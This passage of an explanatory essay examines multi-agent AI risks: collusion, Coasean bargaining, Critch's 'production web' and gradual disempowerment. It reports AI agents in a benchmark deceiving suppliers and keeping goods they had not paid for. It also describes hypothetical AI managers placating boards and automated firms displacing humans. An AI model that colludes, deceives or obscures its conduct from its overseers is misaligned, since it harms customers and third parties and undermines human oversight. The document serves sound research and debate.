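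Collusion isn't inevitable, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among these newer models in four Arena games. All three still deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, which escrow would have prevented. The absence of collusion is encouraging but may not last, since Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned.

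People who build coordination tools recognise that agents could use them to collude against outsiders. ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may help unaligned agents or malicious people "collude and cartelise against humans". Tewolde asks whether the arrangements tested in CoopEval also help agents collude against third parties, and says that evaluations should identify who benefits and who is harmed. At present, two shops that always charged $80 would get a perfect score for cooperation, regardless of the effect on their customers.

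### Paying the people outside the deal

Supporters of voluntary dealing can answer that outsiders suffer because negotiating with them costs too much, and that AI agents could lower that cost. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind makes this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining cost nothing and rights were clear, the people involved would agree on the arrangement with the largest total gain. ARIA's example of a delivery van that pays residents for its fumes comes from Krier's piece.

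Suppose 20 households live on a street, and the fumes from one van do each of them 2p of harm, or 40p in total. The result depends on how much the van saves by using the street:

| | Residents have a right to clean air | The van has a right to use the street |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut saves the van 60p** | Van pays them between 40p and 60p and drives through | Van drives through and pays nothing |
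| **Shortcut saves the van 30p** | Van takes the longer route | Residents pay it between 30p and 40p to take the longer route |

The van takes the same route whoever holds the right. Today nobody would negotiate with 20 households over a few pence, so the council either closes the street or leaves it open to everyone. Agents could negotiate each trip in a fraction of a second. This works well for fumes and noise, and it makes the outsiders parties to the deal who can refuse it.

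Whether mutually beneficial deals add up to a safe outcome depends on rights settled beforehand, because those rights determine who pays. If the two shops were entitled to fix prices, their customers could pay them $1,000 a month to charge the competitive price of $60. Compared with the cartel, the shops would be $200 better off and the customers $600 better off. But the customers would still be $1,000 worse off than under competition, and other shops would learn that they could get paid for forming a cartel.

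Everyone affected also needs a capable agent. A child walking to school may not have one, and people who aren't born yet don't. Those who do have agents may bargain badly. If every household can block the van, each may exaggerate its harm to get more money. If all 20 demand 3.5p, the total is 70p and the van goes around, although a deal would have benefited everyone. Letting a majority decide would avoid this, but some households would then breathe fumes they hadn't agreed to.

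The harm must be traceable too. A sensor can record one van, but a resident who develops asthma after twenty years can't tell which of thousands of vehicles caused it. Compensation works even less well for disasters. Suppose two laboratories make a deal that carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people, which is 8,000 deaths on average. At $1 million per life, the laboratories would owe $8 billion, or $1 to every person on Earth. They would have to pay before taking the risk, since nobody could collect afterwards. Everyone would also have to agree on the odds first.

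### The production web

Some harms come from many deals that each look fine. Suppose 100 households in a valley each own a share of its water, and an automated company offers $50,000 per share. Selling costs a household $30,000 in lost use of the water. Every sale also closes a few more farms and shops, which costs each household in the valley $400. Whatever its neighbours do, a household that sells gains:

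50,000 − 30,000 − 400 = $19,600

So they all sell. But each household then bears the $400 cost a hundred times, and ends up with:

50,000 − 30,000 − 40,000 = −$20,000

Every seller made a deal that benefited it, yet they are all worse off than if nobody had sold.

Critch's story of the "production web", published in 2021, extends this pattern to the whole economy. Companies adopt AI managers, and those closest to full automation negotiate faster and win more business. They trade increasingly with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robotic manufacturing, until the group can operate without anyone else. Their human board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or placating them. The companies gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and people die out without a war or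 a single decision to harm them.

Critics ask why this would happen if each company's AI manager served its shareholders. A faithful manager would explain the danger to the board, and would work as hard to secure food and water as to build factories. On this view, the story describes AI systems with the wrong goals, which is the ordinary alignment problem. If the managers were faithful but stuck in a harmful competition, they would have strong reason to negotiate a way out.

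Critch agrees that the story involves a failure to bargain, but he thinks people are on course for that failure. In his version, each board has told its AI manager to act so quickly that it can't consult anyone, because rival boards have done the same. He also objects to treating alignment as all or nothing, since tiny errors can accumulate. If each of 10,000 successive decisions has a 99.99 percent chance of preserving the original aim, the chance that all of them preserve it is 37 percent. Even a manager that faithfully raises the share price may harm the shareholders, because they breathe the air that their company pollutes.

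Much of the dispute is about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its earnings on people, so it grows by 8 percent. After 100 years, the second company has only 14 percent of their combined wealth. If it spends a hundredth of its earnings instead, it still has 48 percent. Critics expect the cost to be tiny, because people's needs are small compared with a vastly larger economy. Critch accepts this for the long run but worries that ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead in the early years.

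As the critics say, faithful managers would make the story much less likely. But the proposal is meant to work even when agents have unknown goals, so it can't assume they are faithful.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing the law, and a government that lives on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. For example, a general strike would seriously threaten a government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on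 wages, but a government that gets only 5 percent that way could wait for the strike to end.

Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. An employer saves money, a customer gets a better service and an official makes faster decisions. Anyone who refuses on their own achieves little, because an employer that keeps its human staff may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

One reply is that people would still own property and vote, and could live very well on a small share of a much richer economy. Rich countries already support many pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners have younger relatives who pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. If hardly anyone's work mattered, property and votes would depend on institutions that no longer needed people's cooperation.

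A more hopeful reply is that faithful AI assistants would help people notice what was happening and organise against it. By making negotiation easier, they could help millions of citizens act together, which has always been hard. This would work only if people used the assistants this way early enough, while governments and companies still had reason to listen. Both this story and Critch's are forecasts, with much less evidence behind them than there is for collusion.

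### Steps that security would have stopped

Securing every agent against theft, tampering and threats would have stopped few of the steps in these examples:

| Step | Would security have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Two shops agree to charge $80 | No, and firmer contracts would strengthen the agreement |
| Platforms and sellers take advantage of a shopping agent's biases | Partly, if its designers also corrected the biases |
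| A van fills a street with fumes | Only if residents had an enforceable right to clean air |
| Households sell their water | No, because each gains by selling |
| A board hands its decisions to an AI manager | No, because the board chooses to |
| Automated companies use up the oxygen | Only if someone treated this as violating people's boundaries and could stop it |
| Employers replace their workers | No |
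| A government takes people's property or ignores their votes | Perhaps, if people's defences could withstand a state |

Security helps most when someone takes something by force or fraud. When harm spreads through air or water, security helps only if people have already agreed that the air or water is theirs to protect. It does almost nothing to prevent losses when people willingly give something up over a series of deals.

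The 100 households in the valley could have protected themselves by all signing a contract not to sell for less than $75,000. Each would have ended up at least $5,000 better off, even if everyone sold. But that contract is a sellers' cartel that works the same way as the one between the bicycle shops. If a marketplace blocked every agreement on prices, the households would be left without this protection, but allowing all such agreements would let the shops overcharge. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge how each agreement affects everyone else, not just whether the parties consented.
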